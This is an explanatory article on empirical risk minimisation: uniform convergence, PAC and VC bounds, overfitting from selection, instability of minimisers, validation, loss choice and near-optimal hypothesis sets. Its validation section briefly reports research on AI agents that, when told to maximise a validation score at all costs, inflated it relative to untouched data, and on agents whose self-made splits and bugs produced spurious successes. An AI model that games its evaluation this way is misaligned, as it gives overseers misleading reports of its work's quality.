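# Choosing one empirical risk minimiser or keeping many near-optimal hypotheses

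## What is empirical risk minimisation?

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is a method of learning from examples. It starts with a set of candidate prediction rules, fixed before looking at the data, then measures how badly each rule does on the data and keeps one that does best. Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* describes least squares and maximum likelihood as instances of ERM. A large part of statistical learning theory concerns when the chosen rule will also do well on new cases. The alternative is to keep every rule that does nearly as well as the best one and combine their predictions, for example by voting or averaging.

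### One example and the vocabulary

In *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues give an example in which a man has a "medium build" if he weighs between 150 and 185 pounds and stands between 5'4" and 6'0". The learner does not have these four numbers. It must use the weight, height and classification of some randomly chosen men to produce a rule for telling medium builds from the rest. On a chart of weight against height, the true rule is a rectangle, so rectangles are the natural candidates for the learner's rule.

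The *data distribution* is the unknown source of examples, here the population of men and the process that labels them. Each example is a pair (x, y), where x is a weight and a height and y is the label, 1 for medium build and 0 otherwise. The *sample* S consists of m independent draws from the distribution. A *hypothesis* h is a rule that predicts a label for any x, and the *hypothesis class* H is the fixed set of rules a learner may choose from, here all rectangles with sides parallel to the axes. A *loss function* assigns a number to how bad it is to predict one value when another is true. The 0–1 loss, standard in classification theory, is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer.

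The *risk* L(h) is the average loss of h over the whole data distribution. Under the 0–1 loss, it is the probability that h gets the next man wrong. The learner can't compute the risk because the distribution is unknown. The *empirical risk* L_S(h), the average loss over the sample, is easy to compute. Suppose the sample has ten men, four of them of medium build, and a rectangle h contains three of those four and one of the other six. It makes two mistakes in ten, so L_S(h) = 0.2, while L(h) might be 0.13 or 0.3. The *excess risk* of a predictor is its risk minus L*, the lowest risk in the class. If the best rectangle errs on 8% of men and the chosen one on 13%, the chosen rectangle's excess risk is 0.05.

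### The rule and what it leaves open

In symbols, an empirical risk minimiser is any hypothesis ĥ with

ĥ ∈ argmin L_S(h), over all h in H.

The definition uses ∈, "is a member of", because the argmin is a set, which can have many members. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010) point out in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* that several hypotheses may tie for the minimum, so ĥ is not uniquely determined and many different learning rules count as ERM.

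Many rectangles usually tie for the lowest error on the sample. Blumer and colleagues' algorithm returns the tightest rectangle around the medium-build men in the sample. If the true rule is a rectangle, this one makes no mistakes on the sample, and neither do infinitely many slightly wider ones that stop short of the nearest man who is not of medium build. Two programs can therefore both carry out ERM correctly and still classify a new man differently, though whether that matters depends on the problem.

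The theory behind the rule comes from Moscow, where learning machines were a popular subject in the 1960s. *In hindsight* (Bottou, 2013) reports that these machines rested on a variety of mathematical arguments that learning takes place. Vapnik and Chervonenkis found a general argument, which they had drafted by July 1966 and announced in a three-page note in 1968. They published the proofs in 1971 in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*. The ordinary law of large numbers says that the share of the sample in which a single event occurs approaches that event's probability as the sample grows. A learner that picks the best of many candidates needs this to happen for all of them together. This is called *uniform convergence*, and it means that empirical and true risk are within some small α of each other for every hypothesis in the class at once.

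### PAC learning

Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, approached the same problem from computer science. He called a class of programs learnable if a single polynomial-time algorithm, for every target program in the class and every distribution of examples, returns with high probability a program that is almost always right. This is now called *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, where "probably" means with probability at least 1 − δ and "approximately" means with small error. Valiant's version was narrower than the modern one. His learned programs could err only by answering no when they should answer yes, and one parameter governed both the error and the chance of failure. Blumer and colleagues then connected his model to Vapnik and Chervonenkis's results.

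Valiant's setting is *realisable*, meaning that some hypothesis in the class makes no errors, so L* = 0. The *agnostic* setting drops that assumption, and the learner's error only has to be close to L*, whatever its value. Labels in the agnostic setting need not be noisy. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) studies problems in which a fixed function determines every label but may lie outside the class. For example, a detailed medical scan may determine whether an abnormality is present even though no rule in the class labels every scan correctly.

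A *proper learner* must output a member of the hypothesis class. ERM is proper by construction. Ben-David and colleagues also use a patched version, which takes a minimiser but returns the stored training label wherever a new point coincides with a training point. This version is improper because the patched hypothesis may fall outside the class. For example, a rectangle with a few points relabelled is generally no longer a rectangle.

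### The guarantee for a finite class

For a class with finitely many hypotheses, the argument fits in half a page. *A Method of Minimizing Empirical Risk for the Problem of Pattern Recognition* (Vapnik, 2006) gives it in essentially the form below.

Start with one hypothesis h, chosen before anyone looks at the sample. Its m losses are independent, each is 0 or 1, and their mean is L(h). So L_S(h) behaves like the share of heads in m tosses of a biased coin. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far such an average strays from its mean, gives for any t > 0

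P( |L_S(h) − L(h)| > t ) ≤ 2 exp(−2mt²).

This does not yet apply to ĥ, because the choice of ĥ depends on the sample, and a hypothesis that happened to be lucky on the sample is more likely to win. The way round is to control every hypothesis at once. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), and here there are |H| events, so

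P( some h in H has |L_S(h) − L(h)| > t ) ≤ 2|H| exp(−2mt²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives the uniform deviation

α = √( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2m) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, then, no hypothesis in the class has an empirical risk more than α away from its true risk. Now let h* be a hypothesis whose risk is L*. On that same event,

L(ĥ) ≤ L_S(ĥ) + α ≤ L_S(h*) + α ≤ L(h*) + 2α = L* + 2α.

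The first inequality applies the uniform deviation bound to ĥ, and the third applies it to h*. The second follows from the definition of ERM. So ERM has excess risk at most 2α, and since the argument doesn't depend on how the learner breaks ties, this guarantee holds for every minimiser.

For example, suppose the sides of the rectangle can fall only on nine marks along the weight axis and eight along the height axis. That leaves 36 × 28 = 1,008 rectangles, or about 1,000. With |H| = 1,000, m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(40,000) ≈ 10.6. Dividing by 20,000 and taking the square root gives α ≈ 0.023. With probability at least 95% over the sample, any minimiser is therefore at most 2α ≈ 0.046 worse than the best rectangle on the grid.

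The size of the class affects α only through a logarithm, so a million hypotheses instead of a thousand would raise α only to about 0.030, but halving α takes four times as many men.

The bound is also crude. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the worst case, a hypothesis that is wrong half the time, and the union bound adds up failure probabilities as if no two hypotheses ever failed together, although two nearly identical rectangles are wrong about nearly the same men. The first of these can cost a lot. Take the realisable case. A hypothesis with risk above r gets through m examples without a mistake with probability at most (1 − r)^m. The union bound multiplies this by |H|, and setting the product equal to δ gives, approximately,

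r = ln(|H|/δ) / m.

With the same numbers, the guarantee is about 0.001, compared with 0.046 before, and it shrinks like 1/m instead of 1/√m. Vapnik also proves a bound that ranges between the two cases, depending on how many mistakes the chosen rule makes on the sample.

### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

If the sides of the rectangle can fall anywhere, |H| is infinite and the formula for α is useless. Vapnik and Chervonenkis instead counted the different labellings that a class can produce on a given set of m points. This number is finite even for infinitely many rectangles, and what matters is how fast it grows with m. They proved that either the class can produce all 2^m labellings for every m, or the number of labellings never exceeds m^k + 1 for some fixed k.

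The change happens at the *VC dimension* d, the largest number of points that a class of yes-or-no rules can label in every possible way. Intervals on a line have VC dimension 2, since an interval can pick out any subset of two points but cannot include the outer two of three points without the middle one. Blumer and colleagues show that axis-parallel rectangles in the plane have VC dimension 4. Linear rules in n dimensions have VC dimension n + 1. A finite class H has VC dimension at most log₂|H|, so a class of 1,000 hypotheses has VC dimension at most 9.

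In the form that Vapnik gives in *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, the VC bound replaces α by

√( (d(ln(2m/d) + 1) + ln(1/δ)) / m ).

For unrestricted rectangles, with m = 10,000 and δ = 0.05 as before, this comes to about 0.064, so ERM has excess risk at most about 0.13. Later work removed the logarithm of m. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Pointwise Replicable Agnostic Learning* (2026) gives a version of the bound in which the expected largest deviation is at most C√((d + 1)/m), where the constant C depends on neither the class nor the distribution. For a fixed chance of failure, ERM then needs on the order of d/r² examples to reach excess risk r.

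Blumer and colleagues prove that a class is learnable, for all distributions at once, if and only if its VC dimension is finite. They also prove that, in the realisable case, any learner that always returns a hypothesis with no mistakes on the sample will then succeed. ERM is central because, in classification, it can succeed with enough data whenever any learner can. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that this is no longer true in more general learning problems. The guarantee for classification also ignores computing time. Finding the rule with the fewest mistakes is typically computationally hard, as MIT's *Classification Fundamentals* notes, and practical methods often minimise a more convenient loss instead.

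General bounds of this kind can be very loose for a particular learner. Suppose the true rule is a rectangle and the aim is a risk below 0.05 with 95% probability. Blumer and colleagues' bound guarantees this for any mistake-free rectangle with a sample of about 5,100 men. Their direct argument for the tightest rectangle uses four strips, one along the inside of each edge of the true rectangle, each with probability 0.05/4. If the sample has at least one man in each strip, the tightest rectangle misses less than 0.05 of the population, and about 350 men are enough to make that 95% certain. Both figures are upper limits on the sample size needed, so the gap between them does not by itself show that the tightest rectangle is the better choice.

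How close is ERM to the best that any learner could do? For L* well above zero it is optimal up to a constant factor. Near the realisable case the known guarantee for ERM carries an extra factor of about log(m/d), according to Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm*. They construct a learner without it, whose excess risk is at most a constant times

√( L*(d + log(1/δ)) / m ) + (d + log(1/δ)) / m,

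and this matches a lower bound that applies to every learner. Their learner is generally improper. The constant they prove is in the hundreds of millions, so for now this is a theorem about rates and not something to plug a sample size into.

### Three sources of error

Excess risk compares a predictor only with the best rule in the class, and the class itself may be a poor one. The natural outside standard is the Bayes classifier, which gives each x its more probable label and which no rule of any kind can beat. Call its risk L_B. In practice, too, a program may stop before it reaches the exact minimum and return some h̃ in place of ĥ. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, brought this last effect into the theory, and Bottou writes the total as a sum, which in the present notation is

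L(h̃) − L_B = (L* − L_B) + (L(ĥ) − L*) + (L(h̃) − L(ĥ)).

The first term is the *approximation error*. If a doctor had judged the men's build by eye, no rectangle would match those judgements exactly, and more data would not help. The second is the *estimation error*, which comes from having a sample instead of the distribution and is bounded by 2α. The third is the *optimisation error*. A richer class lowers the approximation error but usually raises the estimation error. When examples are scarce, Bottou advises running the optimiser to the end and adjusting the size of the class. When computing time is scarce, all three terms trade off against one another.

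The optimisation error can be negative, because having the lowest empirical risk doesn't guarantee that ĥ has the lowest risk. A program that stops early may return a hypothesis that is slightly worse than ĥ on the sample but better on the population. Nobody can tell from the sample alone whether this has happened. In the example with 1,000 hypotheses, each empirical risk may differ from the true risk by up to 0.023, so the bound does not show which of two hypotheses has the lower risk if their empirical risks differ by less than 0.046.

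The *near-optimal set* consists of all hypotheses in the class whose empirical risk is within a tolerance ε of the minimum. Its other common name is the *Rashomon set*, as in *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019). At ε = 0 it contains only the minimisers. For the ten men above, ε = 0.1 adds every rectangle that makes one more mistake than the best. Typical tolerances allow a 1–3% loss in accuracy, according to *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025).

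## Why does choosing the lowest training error lead to overfitting?

*Overfitting* means matching accidents of the sample that will not recur in new data. In ERM it comes from selection. Shalizi (2016), in *Evaluating Statistical Models*, writes the training error of each hypothesis as its risk plus sampling noise,

L_S(h) = L(h) + η(h),

where η(h) averages zero for any hypothesis fixed in advance. The aim is a small L(h), but the data show only the sum. A hypothesis can have the lowest sum because its risk is low or because its η happens to be large and negative, and the winner usually owes something to both. So the winner's training error tends to be too low, even though each hypothesis's training error, taken singly, is a fair estimate of its risk.

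### A thousand classifiers that guess

Suppose the class consists of 1,000 classifiers, each of which labels every possible input by a separate fair coin toss, made once and then kept. Every classifier has a risk of exactly 0.5. On a sample of 100 examples, a classifier's number of errors is distributed like the number of heads in 100 tosses, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 5. Each classifier has about a 1 in 1,100 chance of making 34 errors or fewer, so typically about one of the 1,000 will do so, and ERM returns it. Its training error is about 34%, although its true error is 50%.

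De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026), in *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, give a formula for this inflation when scores are normally distributed, which is close enough here. If g(N) is the expected value of the largest of N independent standard normal variables, the expected gap between the winner's true error and its training error is

g(N) / (2√m).

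For N = 1,000, g(N) is about 3.24, so 100 examples give a gap of 16.2 percentage points. Other values, also in percentage points, are:

| Number of guessing classifiers | m = 100 | m = 1,000 | m = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.7 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 5.1 | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 24.3 | 7.7 | 2.4 |

As with the bound α, the number of classifiers matters much less than the sample size. Ten times as much data offsets an increase from ten classifiers to a million.

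Real hypotheses are rarely independent or equally good. Russo and Zou's *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) gives a bound on the expected gap that requires neither condition. For the 0–1 loss, the bound is √(ln N / (2m)), or 18.6 percentage points for the thousand guessers. A sharper version replaces ln N with the mutual information between the choice and the scores, which measures how much the choice depends on the noise in the sample. The mutual information is zero if someone picks the classifier before looking at the data, and close to zero if one classifier is so much better than the rest that it has the lowest training error on nearly every sample.

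Russo and Zou also consider picking at random from the k best scorers, which changes ln N in the bound to ln(N/k). A random pick from the best 100 guessers makes about 41 training errors on average instead of 34. Its training error is therefore closer to its true error, which is still 50%, but its predictions are no better.

### The inequality behind the example

For every hypothesis class,

E[L_S(ĥ)] ≤ L* ≤ E[L(ĥ)],

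where E is the average over samples of size m. The proof takes two lines. As before, let h* be a hypothesis with risk L*. By the definition of ERM, L_S(ĥ) ≤ L_S(h*) on every sample, and the average of L_S(h*) is L*, because h* does not depend on the sample. That gives the first inequality. The second holds because ĥ belongs to the class.

The first inequality means that ERM's training error underestimates, on average, even the best risk in the class, L*. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) calls this bias the "optimizer's curse" and relates it to overfitting. The second inequality means that the chosen hypothesis has an average risk of at least L*, and the difference is its expected excess risk. The average underestimate and the expected excess risk add up to the expected gap between training error and true error.

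The share of the gap that comes from each inequality varies a lot. In the realisable case, ERM's training error is always 0, which equals L*, so the whole gap is excess risk. With the thousand guessers, the whole gap comes from the first inequality, and the excess risk is zero because no other choice would have been better. A large gap therefore doesn't prove that a better hypothesis was available.

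Selection can do harm when one of the guessers is replaced with a classifier whose risk is 0.4, because ERM may still return a guesser. On 100 examples the good classifier makes about 40 errors, while the best of the 999 guessers makes about 34. ERM then returns the good classifier only about 12% of the time. Its average training error is roughly 0.34, the lowest risk in the class is 0.40, and the average risk of the hypothesis it returns is roughly 0.49. With 1,000 examples the good classifier makes about 400 errors and the best guesser about 449, so ERM returns the good classifier more than 99% of the time.

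The chain holds on average but can fail on a single sample. A small average gap can also coexist with large gaps on individual samples. In *Uniform Generalization, Concentration, and Adaptive Learning*, Alabdulmohsin (2016) constructs a learner (not ERM) whose average gap is zero, although its training error is exactly 1/2 above or below its true error on every sample.

Richer classes give luck more room. Shalizi generated twenty points from a parabola plus noise and fitted polynomials of degree 0 to 9. Training error can only fall as the degree rises, because a quadratic is also a cubic with one coefficient set to zero. On 20,000 new points, however, the quadratic did best and the higher degrees did much worse. The flat and straight lines also did worse than the quadratic, but because they were too rigid, which is *underfitting*. ERM over all ten degrees would have returned a polynomial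 of degree 9. (A close fit isn't always harmful, though: some neural networks fit their training data perfectly and still predict well.)

### When the winner keeps changing

If luck helps decide which hypothesis has the lowest training error, a slightly different sample may lead ERM to choose a different hypothesis. In the simplest case, one classifier always answers yes and the other always answers no, and ERM chooses the one whose answer is more common in the sample. If exactly half of the population is yes, both classifiers have risk 0.5, and replacing one of 101 examples at random changes ERM's choice about 4% of the time. With 1,001 examples, the choice still changes 1.3% of the time. If 60% of the population is yes, these figures fall to 0.5% and about one in 60 billion.

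In *On the Stability of Empirical Risk Minimization*, Rubinstein and Simma (2010) measure instability as the probability that swapping a new example into the sample changes the returned hypothesis's loss on that example. Kutin and Niyogi had shown that instability falls exponentially in the sample size m when a single hypothesis has the lowest true risk, and had conjectured that it falls much more slowly when several do. Rubinstein and Simma confirmed this for every finite class, proving that with two or more true risk minimisers, instability falls at the rate 1/√m and no faster.

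The proof starts from the fact that, when the number of training examples m is large, ERM almost always returns one of the true risk minimisers. For any two of these, only the examples on which they disagree affect which has the lower training error, and each such example is equally likely to favour either. The difference between their error counts is therefore a random walk, which after m steps is within one step of zero with probability of order 1/√m. When it is that close, replacing a single example can change which of the two ERM returns.

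Exact ties in true risk are presumably rare, but near ties behave like exact ones until the sample is large. In the yes-or-no example with 51% yes, the two risks differ by 0.02, and the exponential decline begins only when the sample reaches several thousand.

Switching between two hypotheses of equal risk leaves the average error unchanged, but it changes which cases the learner gets wrong. The switch also matters when people read the chosen model as a finding about the world. In *Stabilizing black-box model selection with the inflated argmax*, Adrian, Soloff and Willett (2024) used a standard method to select a graph of connections between 11 proteins measured in 759 cells. They reran the selection leaving out one cell at a time, and the selected graph changed in 45% of the runs.

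They then ran the selection on 10,000 random subsets of the cells. Returning the graph that won most often reduced the instability to 11%. Returning a small set of leading graphs (1.58 on average) reduced it to 0.8%, and Adrian and colleagues argue for sets for this reason. The comparison favours sets somewhat, since a set counts as stable if it shares even one graph with the original set. Some ways of choosing a single graph are also more stable. Keeping each connection that appeared in at least half of the subsets gave one graph with an instability of 1.3%.

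Some of the instability may come from the solver rather than the data. *A Mosco sufficient condition for intrinsic stability* (2026) separates changes in the set of minimisers from changes in the one a solver picks. With a continuous class, the training error may also be nearly flat around its minimum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a small change in one example can then move the minimiser a long way. A regularisation term that adds curvature prevents this.

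Other learners face a version of the same problem. Suppose a learner must return one particular good hypothesis with at least some fixed positive probability when run on fresh samples from the same distribution, and that this probability must hold however small the permitted excess risk. Chase, Chornomaz and colleagues (2023) prove in *Local Borsuk-Ulam, Stability, and Replicability* that, in the agnostic setting, such a learner exists only for finite classes.

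### Validation

The most common remedy is to hold back part of the data as a *validation sample*, fit the candidates on the rest, and compare them on the validation sample. If a hypothesis was chosen without using the validation sample, its error on that sample is an unbiased estimate of its risk. The guesser with 34 training errors would make about 50 errors on 100 new examples.

However, validation can only select from the candidates tested. If ERM over the whole class produces only the lucky guesser, validation can show that it performs poorly, but there is no better candidate to select. Suppose instead that the classifier with risk 0.4 is placed in a class of its own, so that both it and the best guesser are candidates. Validation on 100 examples then selects the good classifier about 92% of the time, compared with 12% for ERM on the original sample.

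Choosing the candidate with the lowest validation error is itself ERM, over a much smaller class. The finite-class guarantee applies again, with the number of candidates N in place of |H| and m now the number of validation examples. For squared loss, a lemma in *Resolvable Fourier Degree and Minimax Estimation on the Boolean Hypercube* (2026) bounds the expected risk of the selected candidate by twice the best candidate's risk plus a term of order log(N)/m. The selected candidate's validation error again underestimates its risk on average, so an unbiased estimate needs a third sample. *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* reports that overfitting the selection criterion often worsens performance by about as much as the difference between one learning algorithm and another.

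Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, studied AI agents that do machine-learning research and use the same validation sample repeatedly, trying new models in response to earlier scores. Their bound on the gap between validation performance and performance on new data depends on how many different models the process could have ended with, given everything the validation sample might have revealed. In one design, the agent learns only whether each new model beats the best so far. With 50 attempts, at most seven improvements and 5,000 validation examples, there are about 14 million possible histories leading to the seventh improvement, but the bound is still only 4.7 percentage points, compared with 2.4 for the first model. Agents restricted in this way did at least as well as agents that received full scores. When agents had access to the validation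 data and instructions to maximise the validation score at all costs, the score was more than 10% better than on untouched data at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

An unreliable comparison can lead to a poor choice even when the search has not overfitted the data used for scoring. In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) let AI agents search for solutions to machine-learning competitions. When the agents scored their own work on splits they had made themselves, their average percentile rank went from 56.8 after 24 hours to 56.3 after 72. With fixed splits and hidden labels, it rose from 71.8 to 76.0. Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the difference to lucky splits and spurious successes, and also found bugs that produced perfect scores. Using a separate, unused sample to choose the final solution changed the results little, which suggests that the agents had not overfitted the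 fixed splits.

### Structural risk minimisation

The other classical remedy, *structural risk minimisation*, needs no held-back data. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proposed it in 1974, according to *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* (2009). The learner arranges its hypotheses beforehand in nested classes H₁ ⊆ H₂ ⊆ …, such as polynomials of rising degree. It then chooses a class H_k and a hypothesis h in it by minimising an upper bound on the risk instead of the training error. For finite classes this bound is L_S(h) + α_k, where the penalty α_k is the uniform deviation α from the finite-class guarantee, computed for H_k with its own failure probability δ_k. The δ_k must sum to at most δ.

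In the earlier case of 100 examples, one classifier with risk 0.4 and 999 guessers, let H₁ contain only the good classifier and H₂ all 1,000, with δ_k = 0.025 for each class. The penalties are about 0.15 for H₁ and 0.24 for H₂. Training error plus penalty is typically 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55 for the good classifier and 0.34 + 0.24 = 0.58 for the best guesser, so structural risk minimisation returns the good classifier. This works only because the good classifier was placed in the small class in advance. If it had not been singled out from the other 999, every hypothesis would have carried the same penalty and the method would have reduced to ERM.

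The penalties in structural risk minimisation have to cover the largest gap between training error and error on new data across the whole class, so they are often much larger than necessary. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) describes the method as a cornerstone of learning theory, but says that practitioners rarely use it and that validation is often preferable.

Adding a penalty and using a validation sample both make the comparison between hypotheses fairer, but each still returns a single hypothesis. If ten hypotheses in the same class have equal risk, they also have equal penalties, so the choice among them still depends on chance differences in training error. Choosing by validation error also depends on chance, and another validation sample might well lead to a different choice among the ten.

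## What does the choice of loss function decide?

So far, the loss has been 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. Another loss function can rank the same hypotheses differently, because it changes which prediction is best even for someone who knows the data distribution exactly.

Suppose the task is to predict how late a certain train will be. On days like today it is on time with probability 0.4, one minute late with probability 0.3 and ten minutes late with probability 0.3. The likeliest delay is 0, the median is 1 and the mean is 3.3 minutes. The average losses of these predictions are:

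| Prediction | Squared loss | Absolute loss | 0–1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (likeliest value) | 30.3 | 3.3 | 0.6 |
| 1 (median) | 24.7 | 3.1 | 0.7 |
| 3.3 (mean) | 19.4 | 4.0 | 1.0 |

In general, the best prediction depends on the loss. The mean minimises average squared loss, because the average loss of predicting a is the variance of the delay plus (a − mean)². The median minimises average absolute loss, because raising a slightly adds to the loss when the delay is below a and reduces it when the delay is above, and the two effects balance at the median. The most likely value minimises average 0–1 loss, which is one minus the probability of a. Notes from the University of Edinburgh list these three results and a fourth, for *log loss*, where the prediction is a whole probability distribution and the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Under log loss,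 the best prediction is the true distribution.

A hypothesis makes a prediction for every x, so the ideal prediction under squared loss is the conditional mean, the average of y among cases with that x. If the labels are 0 and 1, this is the probability that the label is 1. The ideal predictions for two patients might be 0.51 and 0.99 under squared loss, while both would be 1 under 0–1 loss. The difference matters if a missed disease is ten times as bad as a false alarm, because the best answer is then 1 whenever the probability exceeds 1/11.

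Judging predictions by a different loss from the one they were made for can make a constant guess look better than an informed forecast. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated a volatile asset whose value each day is the square of a normal variable with mean zero and variance σ². This skewed distribution has mean σ² and median 0.455σ². A "statistician" who knew σ² each day predicted the mean, and a "pessimist" predicted 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 forecasts, the statistician had the lower squared error (5.07 against 7.61), but the pessimist had a slightly lower absolute error (0.96 against 0.97). The mean minimises expected squared error, but minimising expected absolute error requires the median. Predicting the median reduced the absolute error to 0.86.

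Several losses have the mean as their target, and several have the median, but for the most likely value of a count the 0–1 loss is essentially the only choice (Heinrich-Mertsching, 2021, *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?*). Two losses with the same target may still favour different hypotheses if no hypothesis in the class matches the target at every x. For example, squared loss and log loss both have the conditional probability as their target when labels are 0 or 1. For a confident mistake, squared loss is at most 1 while log loss can be arbitrarily large, so the best available hypothesis may differ between them.

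### Surrogate losses

A *surrogate loss* is a loss that practical methods minimise in place of the 0–1 loss because it is easier to minimise. Suppose the labels are +1 and −1, and the classifier computes a score f(x) and predicts its sign. The product z = y·f(x) is positive when the prediction is correct. The 0–1 loss drops from 1 to 0 as z passes zero and is flat elsewhere, so an optimiser has no slope to follow. The *hinge loss*, max(0, 1 − z), and the *logistic loss*, ln(1 + e^(−z)), fall gradually and are convex, so for linear rules an optimiser can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't global.

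The usual justification for surrogate losses is *Bayes-consistency*, which means that driving the surrogate risk to its lowest possible value over all functions does the same for the 0–1 risk. But ERM normally uses a restricted class of functions, and Zhong (2025) points out in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* that Bayes-consistency is not relevant for such a class.

How badly can this go wrong? Ben-David, Loker and colleagues (2012), in *Minimizing The Misclassification Error Rate Using a Surrogate Convex Loss*, give an example with points on a line. In a version with 100 points:

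- 45 points at x = 0.01 have label +1, and 45 at x = −0.01 have label −1.
- 5 points at x = −1 have label +1, and 5 at x = 1 have label −1.

The rule f(x) = x classifies the 90 points near zero correctly and makes 10 mistakes, the fewest possible for a linear rule. Its average hinge loss is 1.091. The rule f(x) = −x makes 90 mistakes, but its average hinge loss is 0.909, the lowest of any linear rule. This happens because the 90 points are so close to zero that misclassifying them barely increases the loss, while misclassifying the ten distant points increases it a lot. Minimising hinge loss therefore selects f(x) = −x, even though reversing all its predictions would reduce the mistakes from 90 to 10.

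With a tolerance of ε = 0.05, the near-optimal sets under hinge loss and 0–1 loss have no members in common, because every linear rule with 10 mistakes has an average hinge loss above 1 and no linear rule has between 11 and 15 mistakes. A rule's scale also matters under hinge loss. The rule f(x) = 100x makes the same predictions as f(x) = x, but its average hinge loss is 10.1.

This is a worst case that depends on most points lying very near the boundary. Suppose some linear rule with weights of length at most B achieves z ≥ 1 on all but a share ν of the examples. Ben-David and colleagues show that the hinge-loss minimiser then errs on at most a share (B + 1)ν of them, and that no convex loss can improve this guarantee by more than about a factor of two. With B = 9 and ν = 0.01, the limit is 10%. In the example above, B would have to be 100, so the limit exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing.

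Zhong develops bounds on a hypothesis's excess 0–1 risk in terms of its excess surrogate risk. The bounds take the hypothesis class into account, with a correction for how far the best single hypothesis falls short of the best predictions available at each x separately. For smooth surrogates such as the logistic loss, the bound grows like a square root near zero. Ignoring the correction and constants, a surrogate excess of 0.0001 may therefore go with an excess error rate of about 0.01, so a tolerance that looks strict for the surrogate can be loose for the error rate.

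A pool of models fitted with logistic loss can miss many classifiers whose error rates are close to the lowest. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) compared two ways of finding competing models on data about rearrests. Among 1,100 logistic models fitted with different penalties, those with nearly the best performance gave conflicting predictions for 10% of people. A search over all linear classifiers within one percentage point of the lowest error rate found conflicting predictions for 44%. Part of the difference arises because the 1,100 models were a small sample of the available classifiers, but finding the full set with near-lowest error still requires searching by error rate.

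### What equal risk can hide

Even with the right loss, risk reduces a hypothesis to one number. *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'* (Hoogland, 2023) opened a series of posts criticising learning theory, and the next post called ERM "fundamentally confused". In one of that post's examples, two classifiers are each right on half of a balanced dataset. They have the same risk but give opposite answers on every input.

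Such total disagreement requires high error rates. When two classifiers h and g disagree on an example, at least one of them is wrong, and with only two labels exactly one is. So

P(h and g disagree) = L(h) + L(g) − 2·P(both are wrong) ≤ L(h) + L(g).

The rate at which two classifiers disagree is therefore at most the sum of their error rates. This limit is 100% when each has an error rate of 50%, which the opposite classifiers reach, and falls to 2% when each has an error rate of 1%. Marx and colleagues prove the same limit for the training sample. A minimiser ĥ and any member of the near-optimal set disagree on at most a fraction 2L_S(ĥ) + ε of the examples.

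Hoogland also claims that the problem goes away near the minimum, where two functions can have similar risks only if they are similar. The bound supports this when the minimum is near zero. When it isn't, the claim can fail completely. In an example from Marx and colleagues, there are 25 points at each corner of a square, labelled + at two opposite corners and − at the other two. No linear classifier can get all four corners right, and the best ones get three. Any of the four corners can be the one a best classifier misclassifies, so four classifiers tie at 25% error. Any two of them disagree on two corners, or 50% of the points, which is exactly the sum of their error rates. All four are at the minimum, so they still disagree this much when the tolerance is zero.

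Actual disagreement can be lower than the bound, since classifiers that err on the same cases agree everywhere, even if they make many errors. Training errors limit disagreement only on the training sample, but uniform convergence lets us extend the limit to new cases by adding 2α. If the minimum training error is 2%, ε is 0.01 and α is 0.023, as in the earlier example with 1,000 rectangles, then any two near-optimal hypotheses disagree on at most 0.03 + 0.03 + 0.046, or about 11%, of the population. The bound does not limit their disagreement on inputs that never occur in that population.

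Squared loss behaves differently. For any two predictors f and g,

L((f + g)/2) = ½L(f) + ½L(g) − ¼E[(f(x) − g(x))²].

Suppose the class contains the average of any two of its members, and f and g both have risk within ε of L*, the lowest risk in the class. Under squared loss, the risk of their average equals the mean of their risks minus a quarter of the mean squared difference between them. The average's risk is at least L*, so that mean squared difference is at most 4ε. Hoogland's claim therefore holds here, even if L* is large. Whether near-optimal hypotheses must resemble one another thus depends on the loss, the class and the tolerance. The converse can fail even for squared loss. Kur (2023), in *On the Variance, Admissibility, and Stability of Empirical Risk Minimization*, shows that in very rich classes a function can be close to the empirical risk minimiser in mean squared difference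 yet far from minimising the empirical loss.

### Is ERM "fundamentally confused"?

The opposite classifiers are part of a wider case against ERM. Hoogland objects first that it hides the probabilities from which loss functions came. If y equals h(x) plus normally distributed noise of variance σ², then the negative log-likelihood of one example is

(y − h(x))² / (2σ²) + a constant,

so minimising squared loss is the same as maximising likelihood. In Hoogland's telling, people used to start from a probability model and derive the loss, whereas ERM starts from the loss and leaves the model out of sight. Hoogland grants that this has done practice no harm, but thinks it makes theory harder, especially for systems that predict probabilities, such as language models.

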